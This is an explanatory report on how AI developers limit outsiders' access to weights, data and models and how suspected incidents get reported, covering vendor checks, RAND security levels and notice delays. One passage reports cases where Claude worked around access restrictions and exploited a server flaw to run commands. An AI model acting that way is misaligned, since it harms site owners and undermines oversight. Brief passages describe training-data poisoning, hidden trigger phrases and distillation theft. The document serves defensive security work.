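# Third-Party Access Controls and Incident Reporting in AI Model Development

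## Who outside an AI developer can reach its systems, and what there is to report

In AI development, third-party access control means limiting the access that people and organisations outside a developer's staff have to its systems, data and models. It goes with incident reporting, because anyone who suspects that somebody has overstepped those limits needs a way to tell a person who can act. These developers are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train large general-purpose AI models and sell access to them.

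AI developers depend on many outsiders. A third party is any person or organisation outside the developer's staff that has access to its systems, data or models. Some are vendors, which supply services such as data labelling, cloud hosting or testing. Others are contractors, who work for the developer but are not its employees, and are hired directly or through a vendor. A developer may therefore have a contract with a vendor but know little about the people the vendor sends. Outsiders also help make the models. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's documentation for two of its 2025 models, which lists data-labelling services and paid contractors among the sources of training data.

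### What is worth protecting

Most lists start with model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters, monitoring or consent, and the developer cannot retrieve the copy. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, classifies that case as accidental exposure.

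An unreleased model is valuable even to someone who can only use it. Developers usually run their newest models internally for weeks or months before the public sees them. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. For those six weeks, anyone with a login could use hacking abilities that were unavailable to everyone else.

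Training code, training data and research know-how are worth protecting because a competitor with enough of them can build a similar model without access to the weights. In 2025 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing secrets about the hardware and software of the company's AI training centres. Know-how can also leak without theft. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a testing firm with several developers as clients may unintentionally carry what it learns from one to another. Test results and details of safety filters are also worth protecting, since they can show an attacker where a model's defences are weak.

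Credentials also give access to systems and data. They include passwords, access tokens, and the keys programs use to identify themselves to a service. In August 2025, Google's threat researchers reported that thieves had taken tokens belonging to a chatbot add-on that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases. The thieves copied large volumes of data, and the add-on's maker said the thieves were looking for more credentials.

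An outsider can steal such assets, misuse them or tamper with them. One way to steal a model without breaking in is *distillation*, which means asking it a very large number of questions and training a second model on the answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have copied its models this way, through an interface open to paying customers. An outsider can also misuse a model without taking it. In an example from Charnock and colleagues, a dishonest tester with a version of the model that does not refuse requests could ask it for help with a cyberattack.

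Tampering gets less attention. *AI Integrity*, from the think tank IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), divides it into *sabotage*, which makes a model worse at its work, and *subversion*, which plants behaviour that serves the attacker, such as a hidden phrase that makes the model write insecure code. It cites a security researcher who, working alone in 2025, planted text in public code repositories. The makers of DeepSeek R1 then used that text in training, which gave users a way past the model's safety training. The researcher had no access to DeepSeek's systems. A contractor paid to write or rate training data is better placed to tamper with a model, even without ever seeing its weights.

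Anthropic's 2026 filing for a stock-market listing names states, insiders and people who seek jobs at the company under a false identity as those who might try to get into its systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The filing also lists the risk that outsiders could pressure honest employees to share data.

### The kinds of third party and how deep each one reaches

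The outsiders with the least access are data-labelling contractors who see a fixed set of answers and mark which is better. Many contractors can do much more. On a human-feedback platform, where paid people converse with a model or rate its answers to produce training data, contractors can often type anything they want. Roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and the vast majority could hold open-ended conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the people with access.

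Early-access partners also converse with a model or give it tasks, but the public cannot use that model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies, including Apple, Amazon and Cisco. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* relays a Bloomberg report that a group gained access on the day of the announcement with the help of a contractor's credentials.

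Outside testers are independent companies, institutes or researchers that evaluate a developer's model. They often need a reduced-safeguard model, a version run without some of the filters and monitoring that protect the public one, because a filter that blocks an answer also hides whether the model could have given it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses cybersecurity tests in which the models deliberately ran without cyber safeguards. Contractors on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms had similar access unintentionally, because the filters against biological weapons did not run on their traffic for eleven months. A company can be wrong about how much access people have, and the error may go unnoticed for a long time.

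Testers and developers describe access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. Black-box access means asking the model questions and reading its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access lets the tester see everything, including the weights. *Fine-tuning*, which is further training on data the tester chooses, can remove a model's safety training. Hurel and colleagues class it as grey-box access and Charnock and colleagues as white-box, so two parties who agree on "grey-box access" may have different access in mind.

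Deeper access makes a tester less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it also gives the tester more to leak. Even access to a model's word probabilities can let a skilled analyst work out its size and design. Most developers have been cautious about this trade-off. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) finds that testers often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. Testing time is also short. Apollo Research, a testing firm, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

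A developer that rents its computers keeps its weights on a cloud host's machines. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure, and that it warned investors that major cloud providers also compete with it through their own models. Software suppliers' access is harder to classify, because a company that provides analytics or customer-records software may never touch a model but may still hold credentials that give access to one.

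| Depth of access | Who usually has it | What a dishonest or careless holder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Rating fixed answers | Data-labelling contractors | Leak the text; skew the ratings that shape the model |
| Open conversation | Most contractors on human-feedback platforms; early-access partners; outside testers | Coax out harmful help; collect answers to train a copy |
| Reduced-safeguard model | Outside testers; contractors hired to attack the model | Get the same help with fewer refusals and fewer records |
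| Partial internals or fine-tuning | A few outside testers | Infer the design; remove safety training |
| Full internals | Very few outside testers | Copy the weights |
| Hosting the weights | Cloud hosts | Copy or alter the model, or interrupt its service |
| Business data and credentials | Software suppliers | Expose records; open a way into other systems |

Hurel and colleagues tried to grade such risks for outside testers. They rate the risk of theft as high where a tester can read a model's internals and medium where the tester can only ask questions. They consider permission to change the internals the most dangerous kind of access overall, and access to the computing infrastructure the hardest to detect and revoke. The latter is a concern because a cloud host has that access all the time. They call the grades indicative, which seems right because they based them on published research,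 known incidents and the judgement of experts who met in three workshops, with Google's support. Developers have disclosed too few incidents for anyone to check the grades against a count.

### What counts as a suspected illegitimate incident

A suspected illegitimate incident is an event that someone has reason to think involved unauthorised access, use, alteration, disclosure or concealment, though this has not yet been proved. Examples include someone apparently using an account that still works after its owner's contract has ended, a contractor running private projects on a model meant for assigned work, and a vendor that seems to have deleted records after a leak. The suspicion must be based on something a person saw or found, rather than a general distrust of a supplier, but it requires much less evidence than a court would.

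An ordinary model error, such as a chatbot inventing a legal case or writing a program that crashes, is a product failure in which nobody has exceeded their permissions. Hurel and colleagues also distinguish model misbehaviour from deliberate exploitation by people and from accidental exposures.

When a model acts on its own, the same event can be both a model error and an access incident. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and others in which Claude used a flaw in a server's software to run commands on it. These were faults in the model's behaviour for Anthropic, but also unauthorised access for whoever ran the websites. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency and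 briefed the White House. The test for an access incident should probably be whether anyone had given permission, regardless of whether a person or a program acted.

An investigation may prove a breach, but many suspicions turn out to have an innocent explanation. An odd login may have belonged to a tester doing agreed work, or a file thought to have leaked may have been public all along.

Few people would report anything if they had to prove it first, because the person who notices a problem often cannot easily prove it. A contractor may see a colleague using a model that neither of them should have, but the developer holds the records needed to prove it. While the contractor waits for proof, the access stays open, and companies do not keep logs forever. Intent is even harder to establish from outside. Delaney and colleagues therefore want developers to record every case in which employees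 or contractors disregard security rules, whether or not anyone has shown malice. They also want a deliberately low threshold for odd behaviour by models, to catch warning signs early.

A low threshold for reporting produces false alarms that somebody must investigate, and a contractor with little job security may lose work over a mistaken report. A nervous developer may also respond to a vague suspicion by shutting out a tester whose findings it needed. These drawbacks are good reasons to treat a report as grounds for investigation, not as a finding of guilt. They are weaker reasons to raise the threshold, because a false alarm usually takes some hours to check, whereas nobody can undo the theft of a model's weights.

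### Four routes for a report

A reporting channel is a defined way for people to bring a suspicion to someone with the duty and power to act on it. Whichever channel they use, four facts make incidents comparable: how someone found the incident, how long the access stayed open, whom the responsible company told, and when.

A report made inside the company goes to a security team, a manager or a confidential line. This is normally the quickest route because it directly reaches the people who can close an account. It suits employees better than contractors, who may have no login to the developer's internal systems and may know only the vendor that pays them.

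Contracts between a vendor and a developer usually set who must tell whom about an incident, and how fast. Both sides need to report, since a vendor may discover that one of its workers has shared a password, while a developer may notice strange activity from a vendor's account. Hurel and colleagues make notice of incidents a joint duty of tester and developer, and suggest that testers have an agreed number of hours to disclose dangerous abilities they discover. The weak point is that a vendor has a reason to hide its own incidents, since it may lose the client by reporting them.

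Reports to a regulator or the public serve people who have no contract with anyone involved. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, depending on severity. These duties concern serious or critical incidents, so many suspicions will not trigger them. Publication is mostly voluntary, and Hurel and colleagues found no comprehensive framework for it.

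A protected disclosure is a report that an individual makes with legal protection from retaliation. It matters most when reports made through other routes would reach the people under suspicion. Whether the protection covers contractors as well as employees depends on the wording of the law. Testers often have to sign confidentiality agreements to get access, and these agreements can deter protected disclosures unless they clearly exempt them.

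### Why access control and reporting need each other

Even careful limits on access sometimes fail because of a wrong setting, a stolen password or a dishonest person, and the developer then depends on somebody noticing and reporting the problem. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors were using models beyond their assigned work. The Next Web reported that this access had been open for several weeks and that Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of finding out. Anthropic's controls had not caught the misuse, and the tip helped only because Anthropic could confirm it and had the power to cut the contractors off. Investigating a report also requires logs, and on the same platforms important ones were missing. The setting that had switched off the biological filters had also switched off the record of what those filters would have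 flagged, so a reviewer following up a suspicion would have had to go back to about 133 million raw transcripts.

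## Up to 2023: vendor checks and contracts borrowed from ordinary companies

Before anyone had designed controls for model weights, AI developers dealt with outsiders much as a bank or a retailer would. The usual method is *vendor risk management*. A company works out how much harm each supplier could do, checks the supplier before signing, puts security duties in the contract, reviews the supplier periodically, and removes the supplier's access when the work ends.

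The fullest public account of the method is *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (2022), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST writes security guidance for federal agencies that many private companies also use. The document describes how a careful company would have worked, but it isn't evidence of what any one AI developer did, because developers published little in those years about how closely they followed such guidance.

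### Ranking vendors and checking them before signing

NIST calls an accurate inventory of suppliers, contracts and services a critical first step, since a company cannot assess suppliers it has not identified. The company then sorts the suppliers into groups, such as "mission-critical" or "standard/non-essential". In a short guide to the same method, NIST (2024) suggests sorting them by their importance to the business, the sensitivity of the data they handle and their degree of access to the company's systems.

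For an AI developer, a cloud host that stores model weights ranks highest and an office caterer lowest. A data-labelling vendor is harder to rank because it may be easy to replace and hold no customer records, yet its contractors may talk to an unreleased model. A developer that thinks mainly about customer data will rank this vendor too low and, because the checks and contract terms depend on the rank, will check it less thoroughly and give it a less strict contract than it should.

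Checking a supplier before signing is called *due diligence*. In July 2026 NIST released a final guide to the minimum research a buyer should do (NIST, 2026). It covers foreign ownership or influence, the origin of products and services, resilience, basic cybersecurity practices, and the supplier's own supply chain (Boyens, McWhite and Calloway, 2026). An earlier draft described the basic version as desk research from public sources, which a buyer should do for most suppliers, even minor ones (NIST, 2024). If a supplier has had a breach, the buyer should find out how long ago it happened, how serious it was and what the supplier did to prevent another.

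These checks get weaker further down the supply chain. A first-tier supplier deals with the buyer directly, and a second-tier supplier deals with the first-tier one. NIST warns that examining each further tier improves a buyer's understanding, but that the difficulty and cost rise exponentially. A labelling vendor may recruit through smaller agencies that the developer has never checked. Several vendors may also depend on the same sub-supplier, so that one breach affects them all. A single data vendor can also serve rival developers, which is why the later breach at Mercor, a supplier of training data, mattered to more than one of them.

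### What a security certificate shows

A vendor with hundreds of customers cannot let each one inspect its offices, so it usually offers a certificate or an auditor's report. NIST accepts certifications, site visits, outside assessments and even a supplier's own written assurance, as long as the evidence is more rigorous for more critical services.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for information security management systems, the routines an organisation uses to identify security risks, choose controls and check that they work. An outside body audits these routines and issues a certificate, normally valid for three years with yearly visits in between. The certificate is good evidence that the routines exist within a stated scope, but that scope may be a single office or product, and the certificate does not show that any particular control is strong.

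SOC 2 is an accountant's report rather than a certificate. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on whether a vendor had designed suitable controls on a certain date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and any failures, so it is better evidence. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but confidentiality and privacy are optional. The vendor writes the description of its own system, and the report may leave out the vendor's subcontractors. It may also not cover the service a developer is buying, which the developer can check by reading the report's scope.

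Neither document covers questions specific to AI, such as whether a contractor can use a model for private projects. Some failures are also the developer's own. For example, Anthropic's human-feedback platforms were missing biological-weapons filters, and no certificate held by a labelling vendor would have revealed this.

### What the contract adds

A confidentiality clause forbids the vendor from disclosing what it learns. For personal data, NIST says contracts should state which of the contractor's staff may see it, how long the contractor may keep it and what happens to it at the end. These terms work better for files than for models. A contractor who uses an unreleased model for a private project may not have disclosed anything, so the contract also has to limit what the contractor may use the model for.

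Screening clauses cover the vendor's workers. Under NIST's guidance, outside staff with access to a company's systems must meet the same security requirements as its employees, and monitoring should increase with the sensitivity of what they can reach. An access agreement can also limit access to certain hours or places, or to people who have passed extra vetting. These limits apply *least privilege*, the rule that each person or program gets only the access its task needs. In practice, the developer often has to trust screening done by the vendor.

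Audit rights let the developer verify the vendor's compliance by inspection or by reviewing documents. They are only useful if the developer exercises them, and its bargaining power varies by vendor. A small labelling firm will probably accept an inspection that a large cloud host would refuse, although the cloud host can do far more damage.

The developer normally has no contract with its vendor's suppliers. A *flow-down clause* obliges the vendor to impose the developer's requirements on those suppliers. NIST recommends such clauses for many controls, including screening and access agreements. But the developer usually has to rely on the vendor to enforce the terms, and a vendor may be reluctant to press a supplier it depends on.

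### How notice slows down along a supply chain

A breach-notice clause sets how quickly a vendor must report an incident to its customer. In its *Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals* (2025), a set of basic practices, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommends that contracts require vendors to report incidents within a time the customer chooses. Many contracts use 72 hours, a figure also found in European data-protection law.

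Suppose a labelling vendor runs its work on a smaller company's platform. Each contract allows 72 hours to report an intrusion after discovering it, and the vendor's 72 hours start when the smaller company notifies it. An intruder enters the platform on day 0, and the smaller company notices on day 20.

| Day | Event | Time since discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An intruder enters the sub-supplier's platform | – |
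| 20 | The sub-supplier discovers the intrusion | 0 hours |
| 23 | The sub-supplier tells the vendor | 72 hours |
| 26 | The vendor tells the developer | 144 hours |

The developer learns of the intrusion six days after its discovery and 26 days after it began, yet both companies have met their deadlines. The delay can be as long as the time the intrusion went unnoticed plus the notice period of every contract in the chain, so one more sub-supplier on the same terms could extend it to 29 days. It can be longer still if a contract's notice period begins only when a company has confirmed a breach, because an investigation can take weeks. Requiring notice of suspected incidents avoids that wait.

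The developer could require the sub-supplier to notify it directly, at the same time as the vendor. In the example, the developer would then hear on day 23. But a sub-supplier may not know whose data it holds, and vendors often dislike their suppliers talking to their clients. If notice still passed through the vendor but both notice periods were cut to 24 hours, the developer would hear slightly sooner, on day 22. No notice clause can shorten the first 20 days, and an intruder may need only hours to copy a file.

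NIST recommends that supplier contracts define what counts as a serious disruption and who does what in response. It also advises including critical suppliers in incident planning and tests.

### Reviewing vendors and closing their access

A check made before signing goes out of date, so NIST recommends repeating it periodically and whenever something important changes, such as the supplier's structure, its products or the political situation where it operates. NIST also says a company that assessed a supplier for ordinary confidential data should update the assessment before giving the supplier restricted data. An AI developer faces the same situation when a vendor hired to rate a public model's answers starts rating an unreleased model's. The contract may not have changed, so a review tied only to renewal dates would miss the new work. NIST also wants contracts to let the customer terminate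 if a supplier's risk grows beyond what the customer can accept.

When the work ends, the developer has to close accounts, cancel keys and have its data returned or deleted. Forgotten accounts are one form of *standing access*, which is access that stays open instead of being granted for one task and then withdrawn. The vendor knows when a worker leaves, but the developer may not. NIST's catalogue of security controls therefore requires outside providers to tell the customer, within a set time, when someone who holds its credentials leaves or moves to another job. SPARTA's *PS-7* reproduces this rule in a database of protections for spacecraft. The rule is another notice clause, with the same delays. Accounts that expire unless renewed are safer because they do not depend on anyone remembering to send a message.

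### Two early cases

Meta announced its LLaMA model on 24 February 2023, under a licence for non-commercial use. About a week later, in early March, a link to the full copy appeared on the anonymous message board 4chan. The link was public, so Meta did not need an internal alarm to find the leak, and technology news sites reported it within days. Meta had no general duty to notify anyone. It also had no open account to close, because approved researchers were meant to have their own copies. Meta asked websites to take down unauthorised copies, but people who had already downloaded the model kept it. In June 2023 two US senators wrote to Meta asking how it had assessed the risk.

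Meta had checked its applicants and bound them to terms, much as a company would with a vendor, but it gave a complete copy to too many people. If each of *n* recipients independently has a probability *p* of leaking a file, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a hypothetical thousand recipients with a probability of 0.1% each, that chance is about 63%, which illustrates why better screening alone could not have made the arrangement safe. Ordinary vendor management was also a poor fit because it begins with a purchase, and these researchers were not selling Meta anything.

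The extent of the harm from the leak is disputed. Researchers quickly built useful work on the model, and Meta released a successor for wide public use that July. The case matters here mainly because Meta had intended to choose who held its model and lost that control within days.

The intrusion at OpenAI became public much more slowly. *The New York Times* reported on 4 July 2024 that an intruder had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. How OpenAI discovered the intrusion and how long the access had been open did not become public. Executives told employees at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but did not tell the public or law enforcement.

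According to the newspaper, the executives kept quiet because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed that the intruder was a private individual without ties to a foreign government, and so did not see a threat to national security. The first reason makes sense under rules designed to protect customers, who had nothing to act on, but a competitor or a state might still benefit from the research. The executives may have been right about who the intruder was, but by not telling the authorities, OpenAI gave up the chance to have someone with better intelligence check.

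### The 2023 guidelines and the UK code

In November 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CISA, with agencies from sixteen other countries, published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. Contributors included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the data-labelling company Scale AI. The guidelines are voluntary and primarily for companies building products on models hosted by others, although much of the advice also applies to the developers of those models.

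NCSC and its partners kept their advice on suppliers close to existing practice. They said companies should assess and monitor their AI supply chains throughout a system's life, and hold suppliers to the standards the companies already apply to other software. For critical systems, companies should be ready to switch to an alternative if a supplier falls short. The agencies' list of assets to protect is more specific to AI and includes models, user feedback, prompts, logs and assessments of potentially unsafe capabilities. The agencies also recommended controls against theft of a model's weights and against copying a model through distillation.

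The guidelines' advice on incidents is based on the assumption that some will happen. Companies should plan for different scenarios, reassess the plans regularly, keep offline backups of critical resources and train the people who will respond. They should also give customers good audit logs at no extra charge, share lessons with others and let security researchers look for and report weaknesses. But the guidelines contain no requirements for screening a vendor's workers. They also set no deadline for reporting an incident, so a developer could follow them in full and still have the six-day delay in its contracts.

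The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) builds on this advice and is also voluntary. Its wording is firmer, with "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A developer that works with an external provider shall carry out due diligence and should ensure that the provider follows the code. Developers shall put "proportionate protections" around confidential model weights, keep development environments separate, and apply least privilege there. They shall also publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports, and create, test and maintain an incident plan. Contracts with cloud hosts should support these requirements.

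That is clearly more precise, since a customer can ask whether a vendor has tested its incident plan and expect a yes or no, while "proportionate" is much more open to argument. The code is also weak on reporting by outsiders who work inside the system. The UK government recommends that organisations encourage *employees* to report security risks but does not mention contractors, who may be the only people to see misuse at a vendor.

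The code has since become the basis of a European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). The standard carries over the code's provisions almost word for word, including the limitation to employees. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Companies have to follow it only if a law or contract requires them to. ETSI also has a companion document on assessing conformance, which could let developers ask their vendors for something more relevant than a general security certificate.

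### Protecting a model as if it were customer data

Much of this method works as well for AI developers as for anyone else, since a stolen password or a forgotten account is dangerous whatever it gives access to. But ordinary companies built their priorities around customer data, where the main harm is disclosure and the people affected can often protect themselves once they know, for example by changing a password or cancelling a card. The law may also require the company to tell them. A developer that loses its own research has no customers to notify, and in 2023 it generally had no comparable duty to tell anyone else. Legal duties aimed at AI developers came later.

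Reporting a theft of model weights does not make them less useful to the thief. If someone misuses a model without taking it, only its answers leave, and a system that watches for large transfers of customer records would probably not flag them. To catch this misuse, a developer has to limit and record what people do with the model as well as which files they can open.

Government advice began to reflect the difference in 2024. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the US National Security Agency wrote with partner agencies for organisations running other companies' models, recommends isolating the storage of weights and limiting access to a small group under two-person control, so that nobody can act alone. That year the research organisation RAND also proposed security levels specifically for model weights.

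## 2024 and 2025: access controls designed around model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out what a developer would have to do to stop attackers from stealing its most advanced models. Weights are an attractive target because they hold the results of training that can cost tens of millions of dollars or more, and a thief needs little beyond rented computers to use them. They are also easier to guard than many secrets. The weights file often takes up a terabyte or more, which makes it slow to copy. Most people who work with a model never need to read the file, so a developer can keep a few well-guarded copies and let those people use the model through restricted interfaces.

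RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies. It studied only the theft of weights and left out tampering, misuse through ordinary accounts, and the theft of code or research. Two of those omissions drew criticism in 2026.

### Attackers and security levels

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories that range from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers have used the vast majority of them against other kinds of targets. Three of the 38 methods involve suppliers: the services and equipment a company buys, the outside code it builds into its own, and the vendors that hold its information. A vendor can expose a developer's information even if the two companies' networks have no connection.

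RAND then sorts attackers into five classes by their staff, time and budget, and for each class describes a security level (SL) that would probably stop it. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | What RAND asks about outsiders and insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Check the reputation of important software; grant access by role; forbid shared accounts |
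| SL2 | A capable individual with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Have the security team review every new vendor and supplier; log visitors; hire an outside company to test the defences |
| SL3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million; also insiders | Confirm that any supplier able to reach sensitive material is as secure as the developer; give no outside service access to the weights; check the background of every employee |
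| SL4 | A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's support | Bar third parties from the weights and the systems around them; tell all employees how to report suspected illegitimate access; vet investors |
| SL5 | A thousand specialists with years, up to $1 billion and a state's support | Make software and hardware internally or buy from exceptionally reliable sources; let nobody work on the protected system alone |

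The experts also estimated each class's chance of succeeding with each method against an average technology company with basic security. They gave the most capable criminal groups a 60–80% chance of bribing or persuading an insider, but a chance of 20% or less of getting a trained agent hired. For the strongest states, they put the chance of getting an agent hired above 80%. Most experts rated only a minority of the methods, and RAND condensed their answers into rough averages, so the large differences are more informative than the exact figures.

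For vendors, the biggest step is from SL2 to SL3. At SL2 the developer reviews its vendors but does not defend against insider threats, which RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. A contractor with a working account can do much of what a dishonest employee can. At SL3 a supplier that can reach sensitive material must be as secure as the developer. Few labelling firms could afford that, so a developer would have to pay for the vendor's security or keep the vendor away from sensitive material.

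RAND recommends that, from SL2 up, developers tell law enforcement about severe breaches, even suspected ones. OpenAI did not do this after the 2023 intrusion. At SL4, a single measure bans third-party access and requires reporting of suspected illegitimate access. Employees should know whom to tell, including an outside body such as the FBI if a senior official is involved. Like the UK code, the measure covers employees and does not mention contractors. To support its emphasis on reporting, RAND cites a US Defense Department study of people convicted of taking data from their employers. In almost 40% of the cases, others had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, though the study can't show how often colleagues notice thieves who are never caught.

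The ban at SL4 would be hard to reconcile with how developers work. RAND suspects no standard cloud service could meet SL4, and an outside tester who wanted white-box access could not take away a copy of the weights. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND therefore offers the levels as a guide for security teams, not as a certification standard.

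### Deciding who gets access, and for how long

Every other control depends on *verified identity*, or confirmation that the person logging in is the person the developer approved. From SL1, RAND asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, and from SL2 it asks for a hardware security key, a small device that responds only to the genuine login page. A thief who has tricked someone out of a password still can't log in without the key. The key does not protect against a contractor who is dishonest, lends it to a friend, or got the job under a false name that the vendor's screening missed.

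Least privilege limits what each verified person can access. At SL1, a few broad roles are enough. At SL3, RAND suggests allowing at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Some of the experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Least privilege reduces the damage one account can do, but it cannot prevent misuse of access that the job requires. For example, a contractor hired to attack a reduced-safeguard model needs the same access that a would-be misuser wants.

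Access also has a length. RAND's rule at SL3 is that nobody has persistent access to the weights and that permissions lapse unless someone renews them. Suppose a developer gives 300 contractors standing access to an unreleased model for a 90-day project. The exposure is

300 contractors × 90 days = 27,000 person-days.

If each contractor instead receives ten grants of four hours, the exposure is

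300 contractors × 10 grants × 4 hours = 12,000 hours = 500 person-days.

That is a reduction of about 98%. The calculation counts days of 24 hours, because a stolen account works at night too.

The figure leaves out several things that can matter more than the hours. If all 300 contractors use a program that relies on one key, and that key stays valid for the whole project, anyone who has copied it can get in between grants. Exposure is then back at 27,000 person-days, while the developer records only 500. The figure also leaves out the depth of access. An hour spent rating fixed answers counts the same as an hour with the weights, although a thief could copy a one-terabyte file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about two and a quarter hours, well within a single grant. The figure is also too low if a thief can request a new grant in a contractor's name.

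*Two-party authorization* addresses that last problem by requiring a second person's approval for any sensitive action. Starting at SL3, RAND recommends that at least two people approve changes to sensitive code, and that several people, including a senior executive, approve each new copy of the weights. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the code around the weights takes effect. Without the delay, an attacker who controlled two employees' computers could propose and approve a change overnight.

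Two people can still collude, but inattention is probably the more common weakness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes this problem among employees who approve commands for the company's coding tool, Claude Code. Even simply disguised harmful commands seem to get past them, probably because almost every command is harmless and people stop looking closely. Short grants make the problem worse because they require more approvals. The 300 contractors would need 3,000 approvals in 90 days, or about 33 a day, and at five minutes each a careful approver would spend nearly three hours a day on them. A developer may therefore do better to approve routine grants automatically and require a second person only for rare and dangerous requests, such as copying the weights.

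### Containing the model and its data

An *isolated workspace* lets people use sensitive material without taking it away. In RAND's strictest version at SL3, engineers work freely with the weights on computers that have no outside connections, in a place where nobody may carry storage devices in or out. Outsiders can be given a milder version, a remote desktop, which shows the contractor a picture of the files while the files stay on the developer's machines. This prevents ordinary copying, but a contractor working from home can photograph the screen, and anyone can remember what they read. RAND also warns that isolation is expensive and hard to extend to many people. It is also difficult for outside testers, who usually bring their own software and test questions. The developer would have to allow these onto a protected system and could also read them.

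*Egress control* limits what data, and how much of it, can leave a protected system. It takes advantage of the large size of model weights. One of RAND's options at SL3 lets approved researchers run any code on the weights if total output stays below about 1% of the file's size per year. For a one-terabyte model, the limit would be ten gigabytes a year, so copying all the weights would take about a century.

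RAND also suggests a monthly quota of one gigabyte per researcher, for up to about 50 accounts. A thief using one account would need 1,000 months, or 83 years, to copy the terabyte, but a thief using all 50 would need only 20 months. The actual time is shorter, because a thief can store each weight less precisely and part of a model may be useful by itself. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the file size. At a tenth of the size, the theft would take a little over eight years with one account and two months with 50. Individual quotas are therefore safe only if the total is also capped at a low level.

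Some of the experts considered output limits an extremely useful safeguard that need not disrupt legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to that work. Even a good limit has little effect on distillation. A million two-kilobyte answers total two gigabytes, a tiny fraction of the size of the weights, and may be enough to train a useful imitation. RAND's separate measures against distillation include limiting how many questions one account can ask and monitoring for patterns across many accounts.

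*Confidential computing* is meant to protect the weights while a computer is using them. Ordinary encryption protects them in storage and on the network, but the chip has to decrypt them to run the model, and a cloud host's administrator might then be able to read them. Confidential computing decrypts them in a sealed part of the hardware that runs only code approved in advance. RAND adds that the key should never leave the sealed part and that the code should release only the model's answers.

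The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step. In 2024, however, the versions for AI chips were immature and did not protect against physical attack, a serious gap when the possible attacker is the company that owns the building. Confidential computing also cannot stop a host from switching the machines off or an authorised user from misusing the model's answers.

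### Noticing misuse and cutting it off

*Logging* records who did what and when. At SL1 the log need only show which account accessed the weights. At SL2 nobody can edit the log, and at SL3 people also check samples while software looks for anomalies. SL4 requires an explanation for every communication that does not match known behaviour. Logs help a developer confirm a report and work out how much an intruder took, but they prevent little on their own and people must read them. They also may not cover activity on a customer's own systems. Anthropic does not monitor how national-security customers use Claude Gov, a version of its model that refuses fewer of their requests, and relies instead on the users' security clearances and accredited networks.

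*Fast revocation* means cutting off an account, key or session as soon as it comes under suspicion. At SL1, RAND asks for recovery tools that can quickly remove compromised accounts, and at SL2 for a qualified team on call around the clock. A breach at Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, shows the value and limits of speed. In January 2022 intruders gained access through a customer-support vendor. Okta's security team received an alert about the vendor's account on 20 January and suspended it about 70 minutes later. The intruders had been able to access the vendor's systems for about five days. Okta told the vendor the next day, but most customers learned of the breach only on 22 March, after the intruders had published screenshots.

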